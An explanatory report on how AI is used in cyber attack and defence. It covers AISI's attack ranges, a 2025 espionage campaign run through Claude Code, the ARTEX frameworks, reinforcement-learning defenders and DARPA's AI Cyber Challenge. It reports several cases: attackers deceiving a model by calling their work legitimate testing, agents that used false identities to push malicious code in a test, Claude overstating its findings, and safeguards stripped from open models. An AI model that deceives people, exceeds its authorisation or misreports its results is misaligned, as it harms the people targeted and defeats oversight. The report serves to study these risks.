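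AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that a model solved the range "the first time we used it".

How the models succeeded is probably more important than their score. They formed hypotheses about the network's services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of greater autonomous problem-solving. That interpretation is reasonable, but the earlier ranges also required less original research because they contained a route for the model to find.

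### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

An error in the range's router let both successful models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which AISI had not planned. So in practice Zero Energy tested what an attacker can do once inside, as The Last Ones did. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation, in which models will start from outside in some runs and from inside in others.

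The network also had no security operations centre and no incident response by people or by AI, though automated protection ran on the machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an analyst to notice something and cut off a machine. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

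Several other conditions affect how far the result applies elsewhere:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The test measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.
- AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, some of which guard stored credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
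- The machines ran with security updates from before September 2026.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations now rely partly on cloud services for logins and security, and the test did not cover these.
- The goal was a single credential. The models did not have to find valuable research, copy it out or keep their access for weeks.

Some of the differences made the simulated network harder to attack than a real one. It had no employees who might open a fraudulent email and no forgotten old systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh thought it may have been more secure than many live company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. AISI also describes its findings as a minimum, because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could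 improve the results.

An earlier independent test found a clearer weakness in avoiding detection. Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra's skills separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at every simulated network attack and every task in finding and exploiting flaws. It avoided detection only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the previous-generation GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy did not test this skill, because hiding from a security team was not part of the task.

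Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which claims that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated the model Critical for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. One way a model can qualify under OpenAI's definition is by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. However, "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Irregular's toughest targets may have been better protected than AISI's network.

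### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known claim that attackers had automated most of a real intrusion came a year earlier, in November 2025. Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state had sponsored the group. The attackers had connected Claude Code to existing open-source testing tools and told the model that the work was legitimate security testing.

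Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In the terms used for defensive systems, the people were out of the loop for most of the time between these decisions.

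Security researchers outside the company objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that would let other defenders check the account or search their own records. They also noted that most of the tools were familiar. Anthropic itself admitted that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so people had to verify the results.

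The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If an agent makes 2,000 requests while a person makes five decisions, the agent has carried out more than 99% of the actions, but the five decisions may have determined where the attack went. The figure is good evidence that the attackers needed far less human labour, but much weaker evidence that they gave up control.

Guru and colleagues returned to the case in June 2026. They found that the group had used 30 techniques, a similar number to many attackers they rated as only a medium risk. The group stood out because its software linked reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft into one operation. They also say the agent decided in real time which data to collect, whereas in the original report, people made the final choice. Both accounts could be true if the agent selected the data and a person approved the selection. Because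 the second account comes from the same company, it does not meet the demand for independent evidence.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Most of the attackers Anthropic has caught used its models in more limited ways. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

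About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malicious software. About 84% asked for help evading defences, such as by disguising code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all recorded actions. Most of these attackers therefore seem to have used the model in the early stages of an attack, and far fewer seem to have used it inside a victim's network.

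That pattern began to change during the year. Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests related to work inside a network, such as finding out which user accounts exist, became more common, while requests to develop new tools declined. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

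The study has other limits. Guru and colleagues chose only accounts with enough detail to classify, and the study omits attackers who avoided detection or used another company's model. Anthropic devised the risk score itself. The study ended in March 2026, just before Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, so it describes what attackers did with weaker models.

### ARTEX and the attacks of late 2026

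The next change came from agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made software that directs language-model agents through the stages of a penetration test or an attack. These frameworks began as legitimate testing tools. Anyone who obtains one does not have to build their own coordinator, memory or tool connections.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) addressed a growing number of attacks that use these frameworks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rise began in September and affected organisations in several sectors. ARTEX was attracting the most attention, and the NCSC also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. Attackers often combine a framework with a cheap open model, or with access to a commercial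 model bought from an illegal reseller.

These attacks mostly succeed through ordinary mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine lists leaked or default passwords, weaknesses in the interfaces programs use to exchange data, and misconfigured infrastructure. The NCSC found nothing new among the weaknesses, but it is concerned that an agent searches quickly, exhaustively and cheaply, so it may find in minutes a forgotten access key that would once have gone unnoticed for years.

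The agents are also easy to detect. An agent that tries everything leaves many failed attempts in the logs, and a defender who reads them can recognise the pattern. The NCSC cautions that future frameworks may give more priority to stealth.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the attacks. Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts. That shows how widely the software has spread, but legitimate testers use it too, and the count does not show how many hosts were used in attacks.

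News reports have connected AI with two attacks on large public bodies, and the evidence differs between them:

| Organisation | Confirmed | Reported only |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The Commission confirmed a cyberattack that used AI, according to earlier coverage to which Martin links | That ARTEX was the tool, which Martin says only "reportedly" |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | Nothing about the use of AI | That some online services were down for days after an "AI-powered hack", as Engadget puts it |

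CNA writes that a UK government department was recently the target of an AI-assisted attack, but does not name the department. Neither CNA nor Engadget links ARTEX to the DWP or cites an official statement that AI was involved there. An outage alone could not show that AI was involved, because a human attacker or a technical fault can also take a service offline. Investigators would need other evidence, such as logs of a framework's activity or the attacker's own records.

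### Automation by stage

The two AISI ranges provide little evidence about the first break-in, but another AISI test provides some. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a separate test, AISI gave agents internet access and a nearly impossible security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that one agent used false identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI believes that no harm resulted. The case shows that an agent may try to get in by deceiving people, but it does not show that such attempts would often succeed.

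The table adds preparation to the six stages of an intrusion. Any shares it gives are of all the actions that Guru and colleagues recorded.

| Stage | What agents have done | What people still do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Written and disguised malicious code | Decide what to build and when to use it | Strong for AI as an assistant: 69% of accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues |
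| Reconnaissance | Searched exposed systems quickly and exhaustively | Chose the targets in the 2025 campaign | Good: ARTEX attacks and the 2025 campaign |
| Initial compromise | Got in through leaked passwords and badly protected interfaces | Obtain the framework and pay for a model | Good for simple weaknesses; both AISI ranges in effect skipped this stage |
| Privilege escalation | Gained an administrator's credential in a hardened simulated network | Nothing in the tests | Strong in simulation; 2.4% of actions |
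| Lateral movement | Spread through a simulated network of about 20 machines | Authorised the use of stolen credentials in the 2025 campaign | Strong in simulation; 0.7% of actions |
| Command and control | Helped attackers build the software | Probably set up and run most of the servers | Weak: a few general remarks by Guru and colleagues |
| Data exfiltration | Sorted and collected stolen data | Made the final choice of what to take in the 2025 campaign | Limited: one disputed campaign; 2.8% of actions |

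At all seven stages, people still decide the purpose of the attack, but machines now do much of the work. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Why tests and real attacks look so different

In Zero Energy, models did original research to get through a network with no known weakness. In the attacks the NCSC describes, agents mostly found weaknesses that a careful administrator could have fixed years ago. These findings are compatible for three reasons.

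Attackers rarely need original research. An attacker who can log in with a leaked password has no reason to run 15 hours of experiments. Zero Energy deliberately removed such easy routes, but many real networks still have them.

Attackers also tend to use weaker models. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off. Criminals cannot easily turn those safeguards off, but they can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and remove any safeguards from it themselves. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the Claude model. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.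 Attackers would then not need a reseller or a way around the safeguards.

Finally, the NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice, so its account could be missing quiet intrusions by more capable agents. Even GPT-6 Astra failed almost half of Irregular's evasion tasks, which suggests that such intrusions are not yet common. But that is a single company's test, and it used a model that most attackers do not have.

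The recorded attacks are therefore a better guide to what most organisations face now, and the test results to what attackers may be able to do in a year or so. The NCSC's current advice is largely conventional. In the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, Haigh urged organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. The agency's advice on ARTEX also includes planting false credentials or files where no legitimate user would look, so that an agent that tries everything sets off an alarm and wastes part of its budget. Even the fastest Zero Energy run would have left a defender about five hours to respond to an alarm raised at the start, but an attack through a leaked password may leave only minutes.

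## How do defenders trained by reinforcement learning decide, and how well do they work?

A defender trained by reinforcement learning uses its policy to choose its next action based on what it observes on a network. In simulated contests, the best policies have almost always kept intruders from disrupting the network's most important server. But their losses can become several times larger when the attacker changes its behaviour. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations and small test networks.

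### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe network defence as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the defender cannot see the network's true condition directly. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present condition and the actions taken now, so the earlier history adds nothing. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, set out such a process with these parts:

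- *S*, the states: every possible true condition of the network, including which machines an intruder controls.
- *O*, the observations: everything the defender's sensors might report, such as a suspicious connection to a server.
- *A*, the actions: everything the defender can do, such as inspecting a machine or restoring it from a backup.
- *T*(*s*′, *o* | *s*, *a*), the transition probabilities: the chance that the network moves to state *s*′ and produces observation *o*, given that it was in state *s* and the agents took actions *a*.
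- *R*, the reward: the score for each step.

Their version also includes a set of agents, *I*, because the attacker acts on the same network and has its own actions, observations and reward.

Training usually adds a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average value of this sum:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

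Here *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and so on. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses a typical value, γ = 0.99. A loss of 10 points then counts as 10 now, about 6 if it is fifty steps away and about 3.7 if it is a hundred steps away. A defender trained this way will accept a small loss now to avoid a large one later.

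### Whether to isolate one machine

Suppose a sensor detects odd behaviour on one host (a computer on the network), and the probability that an intruder controls the host is *p*. The defender loses 10 points if it leaves an intruder alone. Isolating the host stops any harm, but the defender then loses 2 points whether or not anyone has broken in.

Waiting loses 10*p* points on average and isolating loses 2, so the defender should isolate the host when *p* is above 0.2. At *p* = 0.3, waiting loses 3 points on average and the defender should isolate the host, while at *p* = 0.1 it loses only 1 point and the defender should leave the host running. Correct decisions will often look like mistakes afterwards, because if a defender isolates ten hosts at *p* = 0.3, about seven of them will turn out to be healthy.

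A defender can often do better by finding out more. Suppose an inspection costs 0.5 points, takes no time and always reveals the truth, so that the defender isolates the host only if it finds an intruder. The average cost is then 0.5 + 2*p*:

| Probability of compromise | Wait | Isolate | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |

Observations also change *p*. If a sensor detects 95% of intrusions and never raises a false alarm, one reading without an alarm lowers *p* from 0.3 to about 0.02.

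Over many steps, the expected damage from waiting depends on what the intruder does next. If an intruder left alone would do another 10 points of damage on a second host, the expected damage from waiting is 20*p*, and isolation is the better choice when *p* is above 0.1. An inspection that takes time may then come too late.

When a network has many hosts, the problem is far too large to solve by listing every case. If each of 13 hosts can be clean, partly compromised or fully under an intruder's control, the network has 3¹³ possible states, or about 1.6 million. The defender also has to decide which host to deal with first, because time spent on one leaves the others unattended.

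The value of *p* and the two costs are enough to explain the one-host decision, but a trained policy usually has no explicit *p* or threshold.

### How the policy learns

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* trains its defenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms in this field. PPO trains two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, which gives each available action a probability. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation.

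After a batch of games, the algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. It then makes an action more likely if it did better than predicted and less likely if it did worse. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that a few lucky games do not undo earlier learning.

Each defender in that study trained for 2,500 games of 200 steps, or 500,000 steps in total. No organisation could let an untrained agent practise on 2,500 real intrusions, so researchers need a simulator.

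### CybORG and the second CAGE challenge

The CAGE challenges run on a simulator called CybORG, which represents a network as a set of states. Each action moves the network from one state to another if certain conditions hold. The second challenge, CAGE 2, has been especially popular with researchers.

In CAGE 2, the defender protects a factory's network of 13 hosts on three subnetworks. One holds users' machines, another holds the servers that support them, and the third holds the operational server that the factory depends on. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine, and the defender can never remove it from there. To win, the attacker has to find other machines, exploit a weakness, gain full control and then disrupt the operational server.

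The defender takes one action per step:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Scans the whole network broadly |
| Analyse | Examines one host closely |
| Remove | Expels an intruder who does not yet have full control of a host |
| Restore | Resets a host even if the intruder has full control |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service to delay the intruder; there are several types |
| Sleep | Does nothing |

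Eleven of these actions, counting each type of decoy separately, need a target. With 13 possible targets and two actions that need none, the defender has 11 × 13 + 2 = 145 choices at every step. The defender has no action for isolating a host.

Kiely and colleagues, who work for Australia's defence science agency, give the reward for each step as:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

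"Hosts" and "servers" are the numbers of hosts and servers that the attacker fully controls. The formula subtracts one host because the attacker always keeps its starting machine. "Restore" is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. If the attacker controls three hosts and one server while the defender restores a machine, the step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. Restoring a host lowers the score as much as letting the attacker hold it for ten steps, so it improves the total only if the attacker would otherwise stay longer or use that host to spread.

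The organisers tested each defender against three attackers that follow fixed rules. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the network and tries to take over every host on one subnetwork before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise that there is no threat. Each pairing ran for 1,000 episodes (complete games) of 30 steps, 1,000 of 50 steps and 1,000 of 100 steps.

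### Which designs did best

The table gives approximate average scores for five of the submitted defenders over 100 steps. The best possible score is 0.

| Design | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with specialised policies, plus some fixed rules | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Groups of policies that vote | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| One PPO policy | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| Another controller with specialised policies | −17.4 | −57.7 |
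| Policies that vote, trained with a different algorithm | −24.0 | −67.9 |

Kiely and colleagues found that controllers choosing among specialised policies generally did best. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the winner of the first challenge built one. The team trained one policy against B-line, another against Meander, and then a third only to choose between them. The winners of CAGE 2, from Cardiff University, used a similar design and added decoys.

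This works because the two attackers call for different defences. A policy trained against one attacker does badly against the other, while a policy trained against both does worse against each than a specialist. But the controller's task is easy here because it only has to tell apart two attackers it has seen before. A real intruder may resemble neither, and the contest does not test how the controller would respond to one that doesn't.

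Good defenders also reached similar scores in very different ways. The first defender in the table mostly inspected machines and removed the intruder before it gained full control. Others relied on decoys, which take one step to set up but usually waste at least two of the attacker's steps. Kiely and colleagues compared how often each defender used each action. They note that two policies with similar frequencies may still behave differently, because the counts do not record what the defender had observed when it acted.

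The total score also doesn't show what went wrong. A score of −14 could come from fourteen restorations and no other harm, or from one disruption of the operational server and some smaller losses. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a winning CAGE entry, reports an average of −8.09 against B-line over 100 steps. It concludes that "on average" the attacker never compromised the operational server, since each step of compromise loses the defender 10 points. However, the same average could in principle arise if the attacker compromised the server for one step in four out of five episodes. Ruling this out would require counting the compromises.

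### What the multi-agent challenge changed

The third challenge had a team of agents protect communication among 18 drones. CAGE 4 returned to office-style networks and made the problem harder in several ways:

- Five defenders protect different parts of the network. They share one reward, but each sees only part of the network and can tell the others very little.
- The attacker can multiply. A simulated employee who opens a fraudulent email may give it a foothold in a new area.
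- The network changes between episodes. Each security zone has between 1 and 6 servers and between 3 and 10 user machines.
- Actions take time. Restoring a machine takes five steps and removing an intruder takes three.

Many earlier designs cannot handle a changing computer network. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a policy built for 13 hosts cannot take in information about a fourteenth. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by treating the computer network as a graph, in which machines are points and their connections are lines. The policy applies the same learned calculation to every point, however many there are, so it can act on a layout that was not in its training.

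This agent's developers report that it came fifth in the contest, behind four entries that relied on hand-written rules. It is still an advance on the agents of 2023, which did badly after small changes to their network. The random layouts all come from one generator, so they test the agent only on new arrangements of familiar parts.

### What a CAGE 4 score measures

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP treats the network as a graph, while H-MARL Expert divides its decisions between higher and lower levels. KEEP scored −191.34, close to its published score of −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, close to its published −129.53.

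They then switched to an attacker that used the same actions but gained full control sooner, spent more time causing damage and returned more often to machines it already held. In a direct comparison, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the original loss in both cases. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because this attacker does more damage with each machine it takes. Still, a defender's score against one scripted attacker is weak evidence of how it would do against another.

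The rankings are also less certain than they look. These policies give each action a probability and then choose one at random according to those probabilities. The official test fixes the random events in the network but not the policy's own random choices, so the same defender gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues found that the scores of two identical copies of a policy could differ by as much as 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, while first and second place on the contest's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

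Another problem is that each restoration carries a one-point penalty, which the challenge's published reward tables leave out. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. It also accounts for 40.3 points of H-MARL Expert's 50.9-point lead over KEEP, so H-MARL Expert leads mainly because it orders fewer restorations.

The most important finding for human supervision is that the simulator discards any order given to an agent that is still carrying out another action, without reporting an error. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervising program that could detect exactly which machines the intruder was on and ordered the agents to restore them. When it gave orders without checking whether the agent was busy, only 60.5% of them took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. When it waited until the agent was free, about 99% did. Against the more damaging attacker, this change alone improved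 scores by 172.7 points per episode with KEEP and 316.3 with H-MARL Expert.

The supervisor was a program with perfect information, so these gains do not show how much a human would add. But a person who overrides such a system could easily make the same mistake. The hospital analyst might order a restoration, see no error and turn to the next alert while the intruder is still on the machine. An operator's display therefore needs to show both which orders the system received and which it carried out.

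Training is also unreliable. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, and the results ranged from −189.97 to −316.72. A single published policy may therefore be a lucky result that its developers could not easily repeat.

### Choosing the reward

CAGE's rewards are dense: they combine many penalties and apply them at almost every step. Someone has to choose the size of each penalty, and the choice can be arbitrary. In a simpler simulator called Yawning Titan, the original reward deducts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 point for restoring one. A defender trained with these penalties has a strong incentive to avoid isolation, whether or not it is ten times as disruptive as restoring.

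In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which give points only in a few specific situations. They trained defenders in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. For each setting, they trained 25 policies and tested each for 1,000 episodes.

Bates and colleagues compared these defenders by counting compromised machines, because each defender had a different scoring system and comparing their rewards would have been meaningless. The count included machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which the usual scoring leaves out. If an attacker held three machines during a step but only two at the end, the count for that step was three.

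They measured risk as the average over the worst 5% of test episodes, known as the conditional value at risk. Two defenders may both average two compromised machines, but if one occasionally loses ten, this figure will be much higher for that defender.

The table gives their main PPO results as the average number of compromised machines per step, so lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures come from the version in which defenders could also place decoys.

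| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative: −1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive and negative: both of these | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
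| Complex dense: also charges for the defender's actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The rewards in MiniCAGE differed slightly. The positive reward took into account the attacker's permanent foothold, the negative reward applied when the attacker disrupted the operational server, and the complex dense reward was the one used in CAGE 2.

In Yawning Titan, rewarding a clean network worked far better than the dense rewards, both on average and in the worst cases. Every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the defender earns the reward from the beginning and learns to keep it. The purely negative reward did badly because the attacker rarely takes the whole network as the defender improves, so the defender has almost nothing to learn from.

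The order of moves also mattered. Simulators usually have the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, which real attackers wouldn't follow. When Bates and colleagues made the order random, all the defenders did much worse than in either fixed order. The defender trained with the combined sparse reward still did best, with an average of 4.50 compromised machines, compared with 11.75 and 13.24 for those trained with the two dense rewards.

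Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards also produce lower-risk policies, but their MiniCAGE results do not support this. The sparse positive and combined rewards were only slightly better on average than CAGE 2's own reward, which had the best worst-case result. The sparse negative reward was worse than CAGE 2's on both measures. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server more often (0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03), but let it gain full control of machines on the operational subnetwork much less often (0.33 times per episode compared with 8.12). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a stoppage costs the factory.

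Using a reward that does not penalise the defender's actions also carries a risk. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker always moved first, the defenders trained with the two best rewards restored a machine at each of the 100 steps. Restoring this often neither lowers the reward nor raises the count of compromised machines, but in a hospital it would mean a machine repeatedly going out of service through the night. In MiniCAGE, the same rewards led to fewer restorations than the standard reward did, so the problem does not always appear, and a developer would have to check for it in each new setting.

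### How ready these defenders are

Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025), in *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, reviewed 55 papers against a list of requirements for use on real networks. The requirements fall into six groups: coping with change, making decisions that people can follow, learning, working with other agents, sharing research openly and withstanding attack. Fifteen of the papers dealt with defenders in purpose-built networks, and they met some requirements much more often than others:

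| Requirement for the defender | Papers that met it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Plans a sequence of actions | 15 |
| Adapts when machines or subnetworks are added or removed | 9 |
| Keeps its performance when moved from simulation towards a real network | 3 |
| Justifies its decisions as it makes them | 2 |
| Works with other agents | 2 |
| Goes on learning as conditions change | 0 |
| Has faced attacks on its own learned policy | 0 |

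Even the nine papers on adaptation mostly used simulated changes, which are simpler than those on a working network. The winners of the first two CAGE challenges did not meet the requirements to transfer from simulation or to justify their decisions. Vyas and colleagues expect that security teams will not approve such an agent unless it can explain its decisions.

### From simulation to a real network

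An emulated network, made of virtual machines running real operating systems and software, is a middle stage between a simulation and a live network. In a simulation, "restore" changes a few values in a program, whereas in an emulation a machine has to restart, which takes time and may fail. Emulations are therefore more realistic, but slower and harder to enlarge. Developers usually train an agent in simulation and then test it in emulation.

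Few such tests exist, and some of the clearest involve attackers. Vyas and colleagues report that CybORG's developers trained attacking agents in simulation and moved them to an emulated network, where most still worked. The others probably failed because they had come to depend too much on the simulator's separate steps, while information in the emulation arrived continuously. For defenders, a platform from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology lets researchers train policies in simulation and test them on emulated systems. CAGE 2 also has an emulated version, but the code for that version is not public, so outsiders cannot easily repeat tests on it.

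A real company network differs from these test networks in other ways that matter to a trained policy:

- It is much larger. With CAGE 2's eleven targeted actions, a network of 5,000 machines would give the defender 55,000 choices at each step, and real defenders can also stop any process or change any firewall setting.
- It keeps changing, as staff install software, replace machines and move data.
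- Different people have different access rights, which most simulators ignore.
- Mistakes have real costs. Vyas and colleagues warn that an agent trained on too narrow a range of situations might block harmless users or delete essential documents.

The hospital's file migration would cause trouble for all of these reasons. If no simulated network moved its files in bulk, the policy could not have learned that bulk transfers can be innocent.

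Language models might help here, because they have some general knowledge of maintenance and file storage before any training on a particular network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) lets language-model agents defend alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning in CAGE 4, and proposes ways to analyse the reasons the language model gives for its actions. Comparing the two kinds of agent in one simulator is useful, but CAGE 4 scores have the same weaknesses for both. Differences of a few points could easily be chance, and success against the standard attacker may not carry over to another one.

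As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no organisation with a defender in live operation that used reinforcement learning to choose its responses. Software that already responds to intrusions without waiting for a person mostly follows playbooks.

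## Which parts of defence are automated in practice?

Intrusion detection is the most automated part of defence, and sensors have done it without human direction for decades. Machines can also find software flaws largely by themselves, and can prove a flaw is real by crashing the program. They write repairs too, but a person usually approves each one, since a repair can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Judging alerts and containing intrusions are only partly automated, and there are few independent measurements of either.

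### The AI Cyber Challenge

The most complete public record of automated flaw finding and repair comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* analyses the final using the teams' code, the organisers' database and discussions with every finalist. Its lead researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, though they also report that team's failures.

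The final ran for about 143 hours. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after installing them. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems worked through 53 tasks, 48 of which counted towards the score. The tasks were based on real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. They wrote most of them by hand so that language models could not have memorised the answers.

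Some tasks covered a whole program, while others covered only a recent change to it. A system could submit four things:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof of vulnerability: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

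For the first three, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Wrong submissions reduced the total for a task by 6% if a system was right half the time, and by 13% if it was right 40% of the time. Both figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. The penalty for guessing was therefore fairly small until most of the guesses were wrong. In practice, a software maintainer who receives as many bad patches as good ones loses far more than 6% of a working day.

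### How the systems combined their methods

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. Six also used language models to give the fuzzers better starting inputs. For example, a program that reads spreadsheets immediately rejects almost any random string of bytes. A language model can work out the required format from the source code and write a short script that produces valid spreadsheets with unusual contents. The fuzzer then varies these spreadsheets.

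Most teams also had a second route that relied more directly on language models. The model, often with tools that analyse code without running it, picked out suspicious places in the program. An agent then tried to write an input that would trigger a flaw there, using a debugger and records of which code had run. Three teams split this job between one agent that got the program to the suspicious line and another that worked out how to make it fail. If an input came close but failed, a fuzzer could use it as a starting point.

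The three best teams divided the work differently. Team Atlanta combined many independent methods, including symbolic execution and eight patching agents. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, broke the job into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools were inadequate. Theori, a US and South Korean company, relied mostly on language models. Its team leader, Tyler Nighswander, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that the system would still work without its non-AI part.

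*SoK* ran ordinary fuzzing on its own under good conditions to measure what the language models added. The fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. Fifteen of those were in tasks limited to a recent change, which showed roughly where to look. Language models also met input conditions that random variation fails to meet, such as text having to match a pattern or be compressed.

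### What they found, and what it cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results of the final, and DARPA (2024) gives those of the semifinal a year earlier:

| Measure | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |
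| Patches for real flaws | – | 11 |

The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those identified. The systems found 54 flaws and patched about 80% of them. *SoK* also counts more real flaws than DARPA does, with 25 found and 12 patched. Some of the improvement in patching since the 2024 semifinal may come from a rule change. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for the patch, but in the final it did not.

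DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this figure covers any successful submission, including a verdict on a warning, so it is not the price of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counts as patched gives about $6,600 per flaw. One system would need less than that, because the seven teams were often repairing the same flaws.

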